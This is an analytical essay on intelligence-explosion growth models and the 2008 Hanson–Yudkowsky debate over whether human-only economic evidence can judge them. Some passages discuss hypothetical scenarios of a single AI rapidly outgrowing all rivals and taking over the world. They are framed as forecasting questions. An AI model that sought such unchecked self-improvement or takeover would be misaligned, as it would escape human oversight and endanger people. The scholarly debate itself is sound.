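# Can models of an intelligence explosion be judged by evidence from human-only experience?

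## Background: self-improving AI and the study of economic growth

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this process raises AI capability far faster than human researchers did. A fast takeoff is an explosion that takes days to a few years, rather than decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" much more narrowly, only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

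Whether an intelligence explosion could happen depends partly on computers. It also depends on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder, and on how much adding researchers helps. Economists have studied these questions about research for decades, but only with data on human researchers. People disagree about how far such data and economists' professional standards should govern forecasts about machines.

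### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its name. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers date to 1965, called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument then runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
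2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 is hard to fault. If humans managed to build the first such machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on it at least slightly. But step 4 does not follow from slight improvements. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever as much as 22 percent better than the first.

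The argument lacks a premise about the size of the steps. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes one from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the "proportionality thesis": an increase in the intelligence of the designers yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky takes the prospect of an explosion very seriously, but he remarks that many people have come to question what Good called "unquestionable". Cunningham and colleagues put the objection in economic terms, arguing that full automation of AI research need not produce an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs into a bottleneck, an input that is hard to replace and so limits the whole process when the other inputs grow.

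Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), already uses the word "explosive", which Good defines in a note as far faster than ever before in any science. This definition does not require growth to be infinite. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and said only that it was "odds on" that no ceiling exists.

### A feedback loop in one equation

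Modellers have tried to replace "unquestionably" with a condition that could be true or false. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the form that most of them start from:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and the constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r measures how strongly that speed depends on the capability already reached. Economists call r an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. If r is 2, AI that is one percent more capable makes progress about two percent faster.

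Everything turns on whether r lies below or above one. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1), which falls as A rises if r is below one and climbs if r is above one. Doubling times make the difference easier to see. The time that A needs to double is proportional to A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones go as follows:

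| r | Length of successive doublings, in years | Path of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 8, 16 … | a straight line |
| ½ | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 … | quadratic growth |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | exponential growth |
| 1½ | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 … | infinite after about 6.8 years |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | infinite after 4 years |

If r is below one, capability keeps rising forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential. Economists call this case a knife-edge because with even the slightest change in r, growth is no longer exponential. If r is above one, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The numbers for r = 2 match a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and design faster ones, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the researchers'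 speed and halves the time to the next doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where r is above one, in which progress keeps speeding up even though no outside input, such as human labour or computing power, is growing. They allow that r may exceed one for a time and then drop as some input runs short, which would produce a growth spurt.

Ord doubts that anyone believes A would actually become infinite. Modellers expect the curve to fit for a while and then fail, much as exponential growth describes a young population well until overcrowding flattens the curve into an S-shape. The period over which the curve fits may be short and still cover many orders of magnitude of capability. Ord also gives a reason why the curve must fail. Training the next model or manufacturing the next chip takes time, so each turn of the feedback loop may last months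 or years. If the loop can never get shorter than some minimum, A stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each turn. Growth can still be extremely fast. With r = 2 and turns of fixed length, A grows doubly exponentially, so its doubling time keeps shrinking. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite therefore applies to the narrow definition of an intelligence explosion but not to the broad one.

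### Growth economists and Jones's equation

Growth economists study why output and technology grow over the long run. In the handbook chapter *Growth and Ideas*, the economist Charles Jones (2004) gives their central question as "Why is there growth at all?" Living standards had barely changed for thousands of years before the last two centuries. In the United States, income per person rose from about $1,800 in 1850 to $33,000 when Jones wrote.

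Many of these economists try to explain growth through ideas. Paul Romer stressed in 1990 that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine or a piece of land. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write their spreadsheet program once. Each person's income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more researchers make everybody richer.

Romer's model and others of its generation went further. In them the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so that twice as many researchers bring twice the growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. Research effort had grown enormously and growth rates had not followed. Jones proposed a modified model, whose central equation in Ord's notation is:

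dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and L is the number of researchers. δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas they produce in a year. If λ is one half, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 41 percent more ideas, because teams pursue the same results and get in each other's way.

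The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Earlier discoveries also give later researchers better tools, which partly offsets this difficulty, and β measures the net effect. When β is between zero and one, past discoveries still help, but not enough for a fixed number of researchers to keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. When β is above one, past discoveries make even the next fixed-size improvement harder.

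Now hold the number of researchers constant. Jones's equation turns into dA/dt = kA^r with r equal to 1−β, and because β is positive, r is below one and growth slows down. The growth rate of technology is δL^λ/A^β. Every discovery enlarges the denominator, so the numerator has to keep pace or the rate falls. Along a path of steady growth the arithmetic comes out simply:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

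The ratio λ/β is the return to research, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In this model, even a large number of researchers cannot sustain steady progress unless that number keeps growing by a steady percentage.

Computer chips show the pattern clearly. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's Law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that this doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. From such data Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives a β of about 0.2 for chips, against about 3 for the American economy as a whole if λ is one. On those figures, a research workforce that grows by one percent a year sustains five percent annual growth in chip density,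 but only a third of a percent in the productivity of the economy. The two values differ partly because β depends on what the modeller counts as A. The capability of a mind has no obvious unit.

A society can add researchers for a time by moving more of its people into research, but that share cannot rise forever, so the number of researchers eventually grows only as fast as the population. Jones thinks it unlikely that better researchers could take the place of more researchers. Twenty years of schooling make a person more productive, but the next generation has to start from the beginning. For researchers' quality to keep growing exponentially, people whose parents had twice the skill would have to learn twice as much per hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

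### What the evidence leaves open

All of this evidence comes from human-only experience, meaning societies in which humans did all the research. The estimates of β come from human chip designers and inventors, and the limit on L comes from birth rates. Jones writes that new ideas arise from "the hard work and serendipity of people". This is accurate for every year in the data, but in the same paper Jones also considers what might change if machines replaced the people.

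Yudkowsky points out that although agriculture, science and computers all produced compounding gains during those years, humans could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms of thought. An AI could make comparable changes to itself. This is a good reason to distrust a simple extension of the historical curve, but it does not establish how far growth would depart from that curve, because the absence of such self-improvement in humans is not evidence of how strong its effect would be in a machine.

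Forecasters who take an outside view predict how a case will turn out from the results of similar cases, called its reference class. Those who take an inside view use the details of the case itself. They rely on mechanism evidence, which is evidence about the parts and causes of a process rather than the past trend of its results.

Understanding a mechanism can lead to a different prediction from extrapolating a trend. Yudkowsky gives an example from 1942, though he says expressly that he does not mean it as an analogy. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, a few inches at a time. At each step the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. Somebody who knew only the readings would have expected it to level off again. Fermi, who understood how neutrons behave in uranium, announced before the last pull that this time it would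 not. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Fermi's prediction was more accurate than extrapolating the trend because his theory was good enough to calculate with. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands the algorithms of thought nearly so well.

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about what kind of evidence should be used to judge models of an intelligence explosion. They also disagreed about whether such models first needed vetting, which meant testing them against cases where data are plentiful and against rival models.

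The claim that an intelligence explosion is likely is much stronger than the claim that it is reasonable to model one, though the two are easily confused in this dispute. An equation with r above one is coherent, and a modeller can work out its consequences without believing that r is above one anywhere in the world. Growth economists are used to this distinction. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, describes a general model in which growth explodes for some parameter values and settles down for others, and adds that only empirical work on those values can show which kind of model best describes the long run. Cunningham and colleagues model self-sustaining acceleration in detail, then conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback in AI research is not yet strong enough to produce it, though it seems to be strengthening. Evidence from human research may likewise make an explosion improbable without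 making it unreasonable to model one.

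## The 2008 dispute over who may judge the models

Yudkowsky and Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spent much of November and December 2008 arguing on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about how fast an AI might improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and the comments the two men left under them. "Foom" is slang for an AI raising its own capability very quickly.

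Hanson thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that past trends gave some reason to watch for a jump in world economic growth to a hundred or a thousand times its present rate. But he doubted that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below one percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above ten percent. Yudkowsky had in mind a rise that might last a week, though he said his argument would work equally well if it lasted two years.

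Hanson traced this gap to the concepts each of them relied on. He had trained in physics and philosophy and had worked for nine years as a computer researcher, but on this subject he relied mostly on concepts from people who study economic growth. He wrote that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out for himself, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had proven on a range of cases. Hanson concluded that Yudkowsky had to show why anyone should trust those concepts.

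### Trends, causes and categories

The dispute over standards began when Hanson met Yudkowsky in Oxford and proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the growth rates that economists had observed. In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky admits that this had never occurred to him and explains why he thinks the theory can yield only rough conclusions.

A forecaster can calculate an outcome nobody has seen if every part of the problem behaves predictably, as engineers did when they plotted the first moon rocket's path before its launch. When a case is one of many similar ones and people tend to be too hopeful, Yudkowsky prefers the outside view, which predicts from how the similar cases turned out. But he thinks the outside view also fails once the underlying causes change, because people then only argue about which past cases count as similar. A forecaster can then only picture the causal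 process and draw loose conclusions where the support strongly favors one side.

Yudkowsky's example is Moore's Law. Human thought helped to produce it, and all the data on it come from the work of engineers whose neurons run at the same speed. If better-designed minds thinking a million times faster replaced those engineers, he would expect faster progress, and would be "downright indignant" to see it slow down. He does not say how much faster. This seems right, but Hanson also expected machines to speed up growth. The claim that one AI could overtake the world in a week needs further argument.

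Hanson disliked the contrast between deep causes and surface trends. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he argues that no feature is deep in itself, so the useful question is which concepts, or "abstractions", suit the purpose. He gives the example of a hammer. To work out how hard it hits, one needs its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, one needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Its texture and colour are superficial to a carpenter but essential to someone choosing wall art. For the growth of machine minds, Hanson proposed the concepts of growth economics, in which the arrivals of humans, farming and industry resemble the arrival of machine intelligence because each brought a sudden jump in the rate of growth.

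Yudkowsky replied that grouping these events under one heading nearly settles the argument. In "Whence Your Abstractions?" he distinguishes two ways of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. One is to remember that other people who drank it died. The other is to know that a chemical in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle, which someone could infer from the behaviour of organic molecules without having seen a poisoning. He argues that anyone who groups past events together already has some view of what causes what, and ought to state it.

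Hanson then wrote that the distinctive feature of Yudkowsky's scenario is a sudden speedup, caused by a wider channel of feedback, in a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. He added that economists had studied such systems for decades and that thousands of them had vetted the concepts. His description is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrary grouping because it doesn't mention people. But it also leaves out how fast, how large and how well designed the minds inside the system are, which Yudkowsky thought would matter most.

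### Test near, apply far

Hanson set out his general rule on 3 December, in "Test Near, Apply Far". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that the distant future was the wrong topic for testing whether the markets worked. He recommended testing them on a topic that yields many similar forecasts in a short time, with other forecasting methods to compare.

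He gives two more examples. Someone with a theory of how Newton or Einstein made great discoveries should test it on ordinary flashes of insight, since geniuses are rare and little is known about them. And someone who thinks a new kind of matter fills the voids between galaxies should ask where to find or make some nearby.

Hanson defends the rule by arguing that inventing theories is "easy, way too easy". If a clever person can think of fifty plausible accounts of a remote event, an account's plausibility is only weak evidence that it is true. Some of the fifty can be eliminated by testing them on familiar cases, but none can be tested on the remote event itself. Hanson writes that "far is just the wrong place to try new things", so people should reason about remote events with concepts that have worked in familiar cases.

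This method is hard to fault as a way to reject bad theories, but it is less clear how much support a theory gains by passing. Success in familiar cases supports a theory about remote ones only if the same causes operate in both. Physicists have strong reasons to think that matter behaves the same way in a distant void as in a laboratory. But the dispute was about whether research by machines resembles research by people, and no number of tests on people could settle that alone.

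Yudkowsky applied the rule to a past case. He asked how Hanson would have wanted someone to anticipate the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts that could have been tested before there were any humans. Hanson answered that it was very hard to say what else such observers would have known, and conceded that some of them "may well not have had enough to do a decent job".

So a forecaster can follow the rule and still miss one of the largest changes in the planet's history. This counts against any claim that well-tested concepts are always enough. It does not show that a forecaster who ignored the rule would have done better, and Yudkowsky had admitted as much about an even older event, the appearance of the first molecule that copied itself. In "The First World Takeover", he said he was not claiming that he would have foreseen what followed. He might have expected the molecule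 to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop. An observer free to invent new concepts could have produced many theories about that molecule, perhaps including a true one, but would have had no way to tell which one was true.

Yudkowsky had already made a better reply two weeks earlier, in a comment on the hammer post. He wrote that the dawn of life resembled no earlier event, but it was made of atoms that went on behaving like all other atoms. One could in principle have reasoned from the familiar parts to the unfamiliar whole. Such an argument satisfies much of Hanson's rule, since the investigator tests the parts near at hand and only their combination is new. But it also needs a theory of how the parts combine, and Yudkowsky had no theory of minds comparable to chemistry.

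Under the same post, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could have predicted the ongoing financial crisis well enough to make money, as some people had, by following Hanson's advice. Hanson's printed reply does not address this. The next day Yudkowsky remarked that people whose financial models did not allow house prices to fall had also defended the models as standard in their industry. That is a good warning against trusting a method because professionals use it, but a much weaker objection to Hanson's rule. House prices had fallen before in many places, so anyone who tested those models on available data could have found the fault.

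### Several theories for one history

On 4 December Yudkowsky answered the rule in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He says he too tries to use concepts he can check. He had claimed, for instance, that AI programs with different designs would have difficulty sharing what they had learned, and anyone could see that the programs of 2008 shared very little. But he thinks checking a concept against history achieves less than it seems to, because several concepts often fit the same history equally well.

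He takes an example from the economics of growth. Some theorists had supposed that people make new ideas by combining old ones. If there are N ideas and people combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

N! / (3! (N − 3)!)

Ten ideas can form 120 combinations of three, 100 ideas can form 161,700, and 1,000 ideas can form about 166 million. There are soon more combinations than people can explore, and from then on progress depends on how many people are exploring them. An economist can compare that last prediction with data.

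Yudkowsky points out that by then the argument no longer depends on the formula. Combining ideas two or four at a time would also produce far more than anyone could explore, and many theories that don't involve combination would give the same result. At most, the data support the claim that there are more ideas than people to exploit them, and Yudkowsky's friends in venture capital would have laughed at the notion that really good ideas are unlimited. This may not matter for forecasting an ordinary human economy, but it matters a great deal when research becomes cheap, because the supply and quality of the remaining ideas may then become the limit, and the historical fit never tested that part of the theory.

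Moore's Law raises the same difficulty. It can be read as relating computing power to time, to investment (with ever larger sums needed for each doubling), or to the amount of thinking researchers do. Time, spending and research all increased together, so each reading fits the curve. If researchers thought twice as fast, the curve would stay the same on the first reading and steepen on the third. On the investment reading, the result would depend on whether faster thinking made the money go further. Yudkowsky thought it silly to suppose that fifty years of chip design would have kept to the same timetable if the designers had been running on the latest chips. He is surely right that time alone does not improve chips, but his example does not show how much the curve would have steepened.

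Even a trend that continues can mislead people who apply it badly. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power and expected AI to arrive when computers matched it, which he calculated would be around 2008. The largest computers of 2008 were more powerful than he had predicted, but AI had not arrived. He had put much more effort into estimating the brain's computing power than into asking whether an AI would need that much, or whether that much would be enough to produce one.

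Hanson asked whether this meant that growth economics was useless as a source of concepts, or no better than any other source, or that Yudkowsky's own concepts were just as good. He also asked whether any existing literature supported Yudkowsky's premise that natural selection had met no diminishing returns as it enlarged brains. He thought the result was publishable if it was new, though a journal would want more analysis. Yudkowsky did not know whether anybody had studied the question. He blamed this on the habit researchers in every field have of analysing what they need for their own work.

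Hanson then objected to the word "verify". He had set a lower standard, asking only that people "vet and validate" their concepts by testing them against data and against one another. Many researchers in growth theory had done this full-time for decades. He argued that even if Yudkowsky's subject was far from theirs, new concepts still needed vetting.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a point. The fact that several theories fit the same history is no reason to treat all theories alike, and a theory that has survived some comparison with data and rivals is usually a better bet than one that has survived none. Yudkowsky had said that nobody gets a free lunch in futurism. But the lower standard for vetting means Hanson can conclude less from a model that meets it. A model can become respectable through one successful use while most of its claims remain untested, as the model of combined ideas shows.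 It makes more sense to ask which of a model's claims people have vetted, and over what range of conditions, than whether they have vetted the model.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to suppose that computers had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in 1970. He asked which concepts Hanson would use to describe what happened next to Moore's Law, and whether hundreds of researchers had vetted those concepts. Hanson cited a paper of his own, which he called "early and crude" and which makes its own new assumptions. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions would disqualify a model, and whether Hanson could state the criterion explicitly. He feared that people would call models "unvetted" only when they disliked the conclusions.

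Hanson answered by citing customs of economic modelling, such as treating labour as one aggregate quantity in a simple model. He gave no general test. He may still have had a standard, since professionals often apply standards they cannot write down, but it is awkward for him to apply an unstated one in his own dispute.

### Hanson's other objections

Yudkowsky came to suspect that vetting was not Hanson's real reason for doubting him. Hanson did have other reasons, which he gave openly, and none of them depends on respect for economists.

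In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson imagines a company that surveys many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much slower or much faster than the rate of interest. The company concludes that the product is a good investment, since even a tiny chance of the fast case, in which it earns billions, outweighs the likely loss of one million. But very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's choice between an AI that stays slow and one that explodes had the same fault. Yudkowsky replied that most AIs would not take off, but that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law forbids such growth. Hanson had claimed only that "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens" is weak evidence that one will, not that a universal law forbids it.

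Hanson also thought feedback loops were far too common to be alarming. For example, better transport allows a larger and more specialised economy, which in turn builds better transport. Usually dozens of factors change together, several of them in such loops, but the total still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Yudkowsky held that recursion was different because its output changes the design of the system doing the improving. Hanson's objection still applies, because feedback brings an explosion only if r, the exponent in the basic growth equation, exceeds one. Anyone arguing for an explosion therefore has to show that the loop is strong enough to overcome whatever holds it back, not just that a new loop exists.

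Hanson mainly doubted that one project would leave all the others behind. In "Wrapping Up" he separates an AI's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it has accumulated. If AIs improve mostly by gathering content, and their developers share standards and trade with one another, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any single project pulling far ahead. To pull far ahead, a project would need a long series of powerful insights about architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson estimated that going from an insignificant AI to one that could take over the world would require an increase of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings.

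Yudkowsky disputed the calculation. He pictured an AI reaching a critical point after some years of work, then improving by two to six orders of magnitude, enough to develop nanotechnology, and improving further after that. At the lower end of that range, twenty doublings would be plenty. He also argued that an AI could go well beyond human ability just by correcting the obvious flaws in human thinking. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

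Objections like these were a problem for anyone confident of a fast takeoff. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very high confidence in one would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because advocates had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower takeoff. Some readers became much more sympathetic to slow takeoffs after other people published those arguments.

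### Authority and evidence

Yudkowsky explained his suspicion on 8 December, in "True Sources of Disagreement". Hanson's models seemed to him full of little black boxes that behaved like humans, except that they cost less to make. His own argument was about opening the boxes to make the minds inside faster or larger, or to redesign them. If Hanson rejected every such possibility as unvetted, there was not much left for them to discuss. Yudkowsky agreed that unvetted concepts often fail. But he expected a ban on them to exclude the most important influence on the future merely because it was hard to analyse. (Hanson later answered that the agents in economic models need not be human at all.)

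The post also compared an equation from Yudkowsky with one from Hanson and asked which had better support from experience. Hanson replied in the comments that most readers of the blog could not tell. He said that thousands of specialists had spent decades vetting models of how whole systems grow, and that "they are in the best position to judge".

Yudkowsky would not accept this as it stood. He distinguished an appeal to evidence, in which Hanson would show how well the data fitted particular growth models, from an appeal to authority, in which the profession's verdict would be trusted because of its good habits. Yudkowsky was not persuaded by those habits here, because growth economists' professional experience was "entirely about humans" and he doubted that they had considered what happens when basic assumptions break. He expected their standards to work only for describing humans.

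The distinction is useful, though authority is also evidence of a kind. Someone who cannot follow a growth model still learns something from hearing that most specialists reject it. How much they learn depends on whether the specialists have been right about similar questions, whether they have looked at this one and whether they agree with each other. As Yudkowsky said, growth economists' track record came from human economies. It is also unclear whether many of them had looked at this question. Hanson wrote that the growth Yudkowsky described went far beyond what the vast majority of growth economists and AI researchers would estimate. That is probably true, but he was guessing at their opinions and cited no survey.

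Ten years before the dispute, Hanson had given a reason for caution about how far economists agreed. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, an online message about his own modelling, Hanson (1998) explained that he had treated technical progress as coming from outside the economy because economists had "less consensus on how to model endogenous growth", meaning growth in which the model explains the progress itself. He did not want anybody to accuse him of choosing a model that would give dramatic results. But a theory of self-improving AI has to explain progress from within, so economists agreed least about the part of Yudkowsky's argument that most needed checking. They may have come closer to agreement by 2008.

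Yudkowsky's objection also has a limit. In 2008 nobody, including Yudkowsky, had professional experience of machines that improved themselves. If experience with humans is a poor qualification for judging the models, the economists' verdict deserves less weight, but Yudkowsky's own view doesn't deserve more as a result.

Yudkowsky said in the same comment that he did not reject authority in general. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he argues that an expert's opinion is informative until one fully knows the arguments, and adds very little afterwards. In *The rhythm of disagreement*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that people should be slower to contradict a large majority of experts than a small one, and slower still outside their own field. By that advice, he should defer somewhat to growth economists on growth, but he did not do so here because he did not think a self-improving AI fell within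 their field.

### The search for a referee

Since Hanson thought specialists should decide, Yudkowsky offered to ask one and suggested the economist James Miller, who had written a guest post for the debate. He wanted economists to say which parts of each model they considered vetted, and on what evidence, and which parts they did not. He said he might not trust their answers, but he would at least know the standards by which Hanson was judging him.

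This was the most promising suggestion in the exchange. A list of the assumptions, with the evidence for each, would have let both men see which ones rested on facts about humans. Outsiders could have examined the list too, whereas a general verdict that only one model was respectable would have given them nothing to examine.

Hanson was not sure that Miller had done much research on growth, so he proposed his colleague Garett Jones, who is not the Charles Jones of the growth equation. This was a sensible choice, since few economists can have thought harder about how intelligence affects growth. His Mercatus Center staff profile, *Garett Jones*, lists the microfoundations of economic growth among his specialities. A post on the economics blog EconLog later introduced him as "arguably the world's leading authority on the macroeconomics of intelligence" and praised a paper on IQ and economic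 growth that he had written with the psychologist Joel Schneider. But that paper was about human intelligence, and the differences between nations' average scores are tiny compared with the differences between minds that Yudkowsky was considering. Jones could have said with authority what growth economists accept, but he had no more data on machines than anyone else.

Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones, since that could make Jones a biased judge. He said he held himself to the same rule. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman seemed to have independently reached one of Yudkowsky's ideas, that general AI mostly fails to work until all its parts are in place. But Yudkowsky did not cite him in support, because the two had since talked and Cheeseman was no longer unbiased.

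Hanson replied that Jones had seen his growth paper and liked it, but they had never discussed Yudkowsky's concepts. He had once sent Jones a link to Yudkowsky's earlier post "Economic Definition of Intelligence?", and he offered to forward Jones's reply. Yudkowsky said that would be fine.

Hanson and Yudkowsky publish no reply from Jones and no judgment of the models from either economist. The reply Hanson promised concerned a post about defining intelligence, written before the debate began, so it probably would not have decided between the equations.

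### Hanson's later version of the rule

Yudkowsky later complained of what he called "reference class tennis", in which each side declares that AI is like its own favourite set of past cases and refuses to change its mind. He said Hanson's favourites were the farming and industrial revolutions. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson denied believing in one true analogy and restated what he had meant by warning against unvetted concepts.

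The restatement is milder than the 2008 slogan. Hanson treats the arrivals of humans, farming and industry as a "useful if weak" starting point for estimating how often growth jumps and who gains from it. He grants that a new problem may call for some new concepts, and objects only to people who largely ignore the old ones. He also grants that AI's ability to redesign minds would be a new factor. But he argues that many dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, while overall growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. One more factor is therefore unlikely to set off an explosion, in his view, unless what we know about the causes of growth gives us reason to think it unusually powerful.

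Three jumps among many dozens of factors do suggest a low probability, though hardly a negligible one, and the figure depends on what counts as a factor. Yudkowsky would add that redesigning minds is the sort of factor we should expect to be unusually powerful. To that extent, the two had returned to a question about causes, which evidence could in principle settle.

Hanson also said that growth economics should guide thinking about AI only "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". Once people can watch AI systems improving AI systems, the process is no longer far away in his sense, and any model of it, including an economist's, has to be tested against the new data.

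## Two models held to the same standard

Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a model, so we can check whether Hanson applied the demand for vetting evenly. Hanson had cited his own paper on machine intelligence. Yudkowsky said there was a "very simple and obvious" model of researchers who speed up along with their computers, and that it needed fewer new assumptions. He asked whether Hanson would think it just as good. Yudkowsky published the model on 5 December 2008.

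### Hanson's economy of people and machines

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 1998, starts with an equation of a kind that economists had used for decades:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is the output of the world economy, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents are elasticities, so if α is 0.25, 1% more labour produces 0.25% more output. Hanson's new step is to write labour as a sum, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace humans.

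At first these machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds them and U is zero. People buy ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually it pays to buy a machine that does a person's job. Investors then build such machines until the machines earn no more than ordinary computers. From that point wages fall as fast as the price of computers. Humans may still grow richer, but only if they own capital.

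Along a path of steady growth, the growth rate of output is:

(growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machines do all the work, α in this formula drops to zero and its old value is added to γ. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He lets technology grow by 1 percent a year and the human population by 1.5 percent, and he assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 34.7 percent. In percent per year, the sums are:

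- without machine intelligence: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / 0.48 = 4.3
- with machine intelligence: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / 0.23 = 45

The top line becomes five times larger because the rapid fall in computer prices now makes labour cheaper too. The bottom line halves because the economy can now reinvest its output in making more workers.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Hanson's paper explains the falling prices. Hanson said it used a simple model of endogenous growth, which would explain them. Yudkowsky read the paper and said it took Moore's Law as given. Each was right about part of the paper. In the main models, including the one that yields 45 percent, Hanson assumes that prices fall at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. In one short variation, he explains the fall through "learning by doing", where computers get cheaper as the economy accumulates experience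 with them, and general technology improves as total past output rises.

That variation behaves very differently. Hanson chooses the strength of learning so that, before machines replace anyone, the economy doubles every 16 years. He then lets machines take over a small part of labour's contribution to output.

| Version of Hanson's model | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|
| No machine intelligence | 16 years |
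| Machines do all the work | 18 months |
| Same, but some jobs stay exclusively human (α falls to 0.05) | 27 months |
| Machines do all the work, and α, β and γ are 20 percent larger | under 6 months |
| Learning by doing, α falls from 0.25 to 0.241 | 13 months |
| Learning by doing, α falls from 0.25 to 0.24 | no steady rate; growth keeps accelerating |

Hanson's paper, which he cited against Yudkowsky, also contains a runaway, and it begins when machines have replaced only 4 percent of labour's contribution. Hanson did not offer this as a forecast, and in the rest of the paper he assumed that progress came from outside the model.

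He did relax another assumption, that computers suddenly become able to do every job. In a later version he ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them, and machines first take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. A computer that does one job still makes the people in all the other jobs more productive, so wages can rise for a long time while automation spreads. Automation can also spread quickly, and in one example machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years.

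### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines that the engineers who design computer chips are uploads, human minds running as software on the chips they design. Everyone else, including the customers and investors, also runs on these chips. Robots give the engineers hands and senses that speed up at the same rate as their minds.

Yudkowsky then adopts the reading of Moore's Law in which progress depends on the time engineers experience rather than on calendar time.

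Let y be the research time the engineers have experienced and S the speed of their computers. With suitable units, Moore's Law becomes S = e^y. Engineers who run at speed S also experience time at speed S, so:

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. The equation looks more extreme than it is, because y is also the logarithm of speed. Written in terms of speed itself, it is:

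dS/dt = kS²

This is Ord's basic equation with r equal to 2, as in Solomonoff's toy model.

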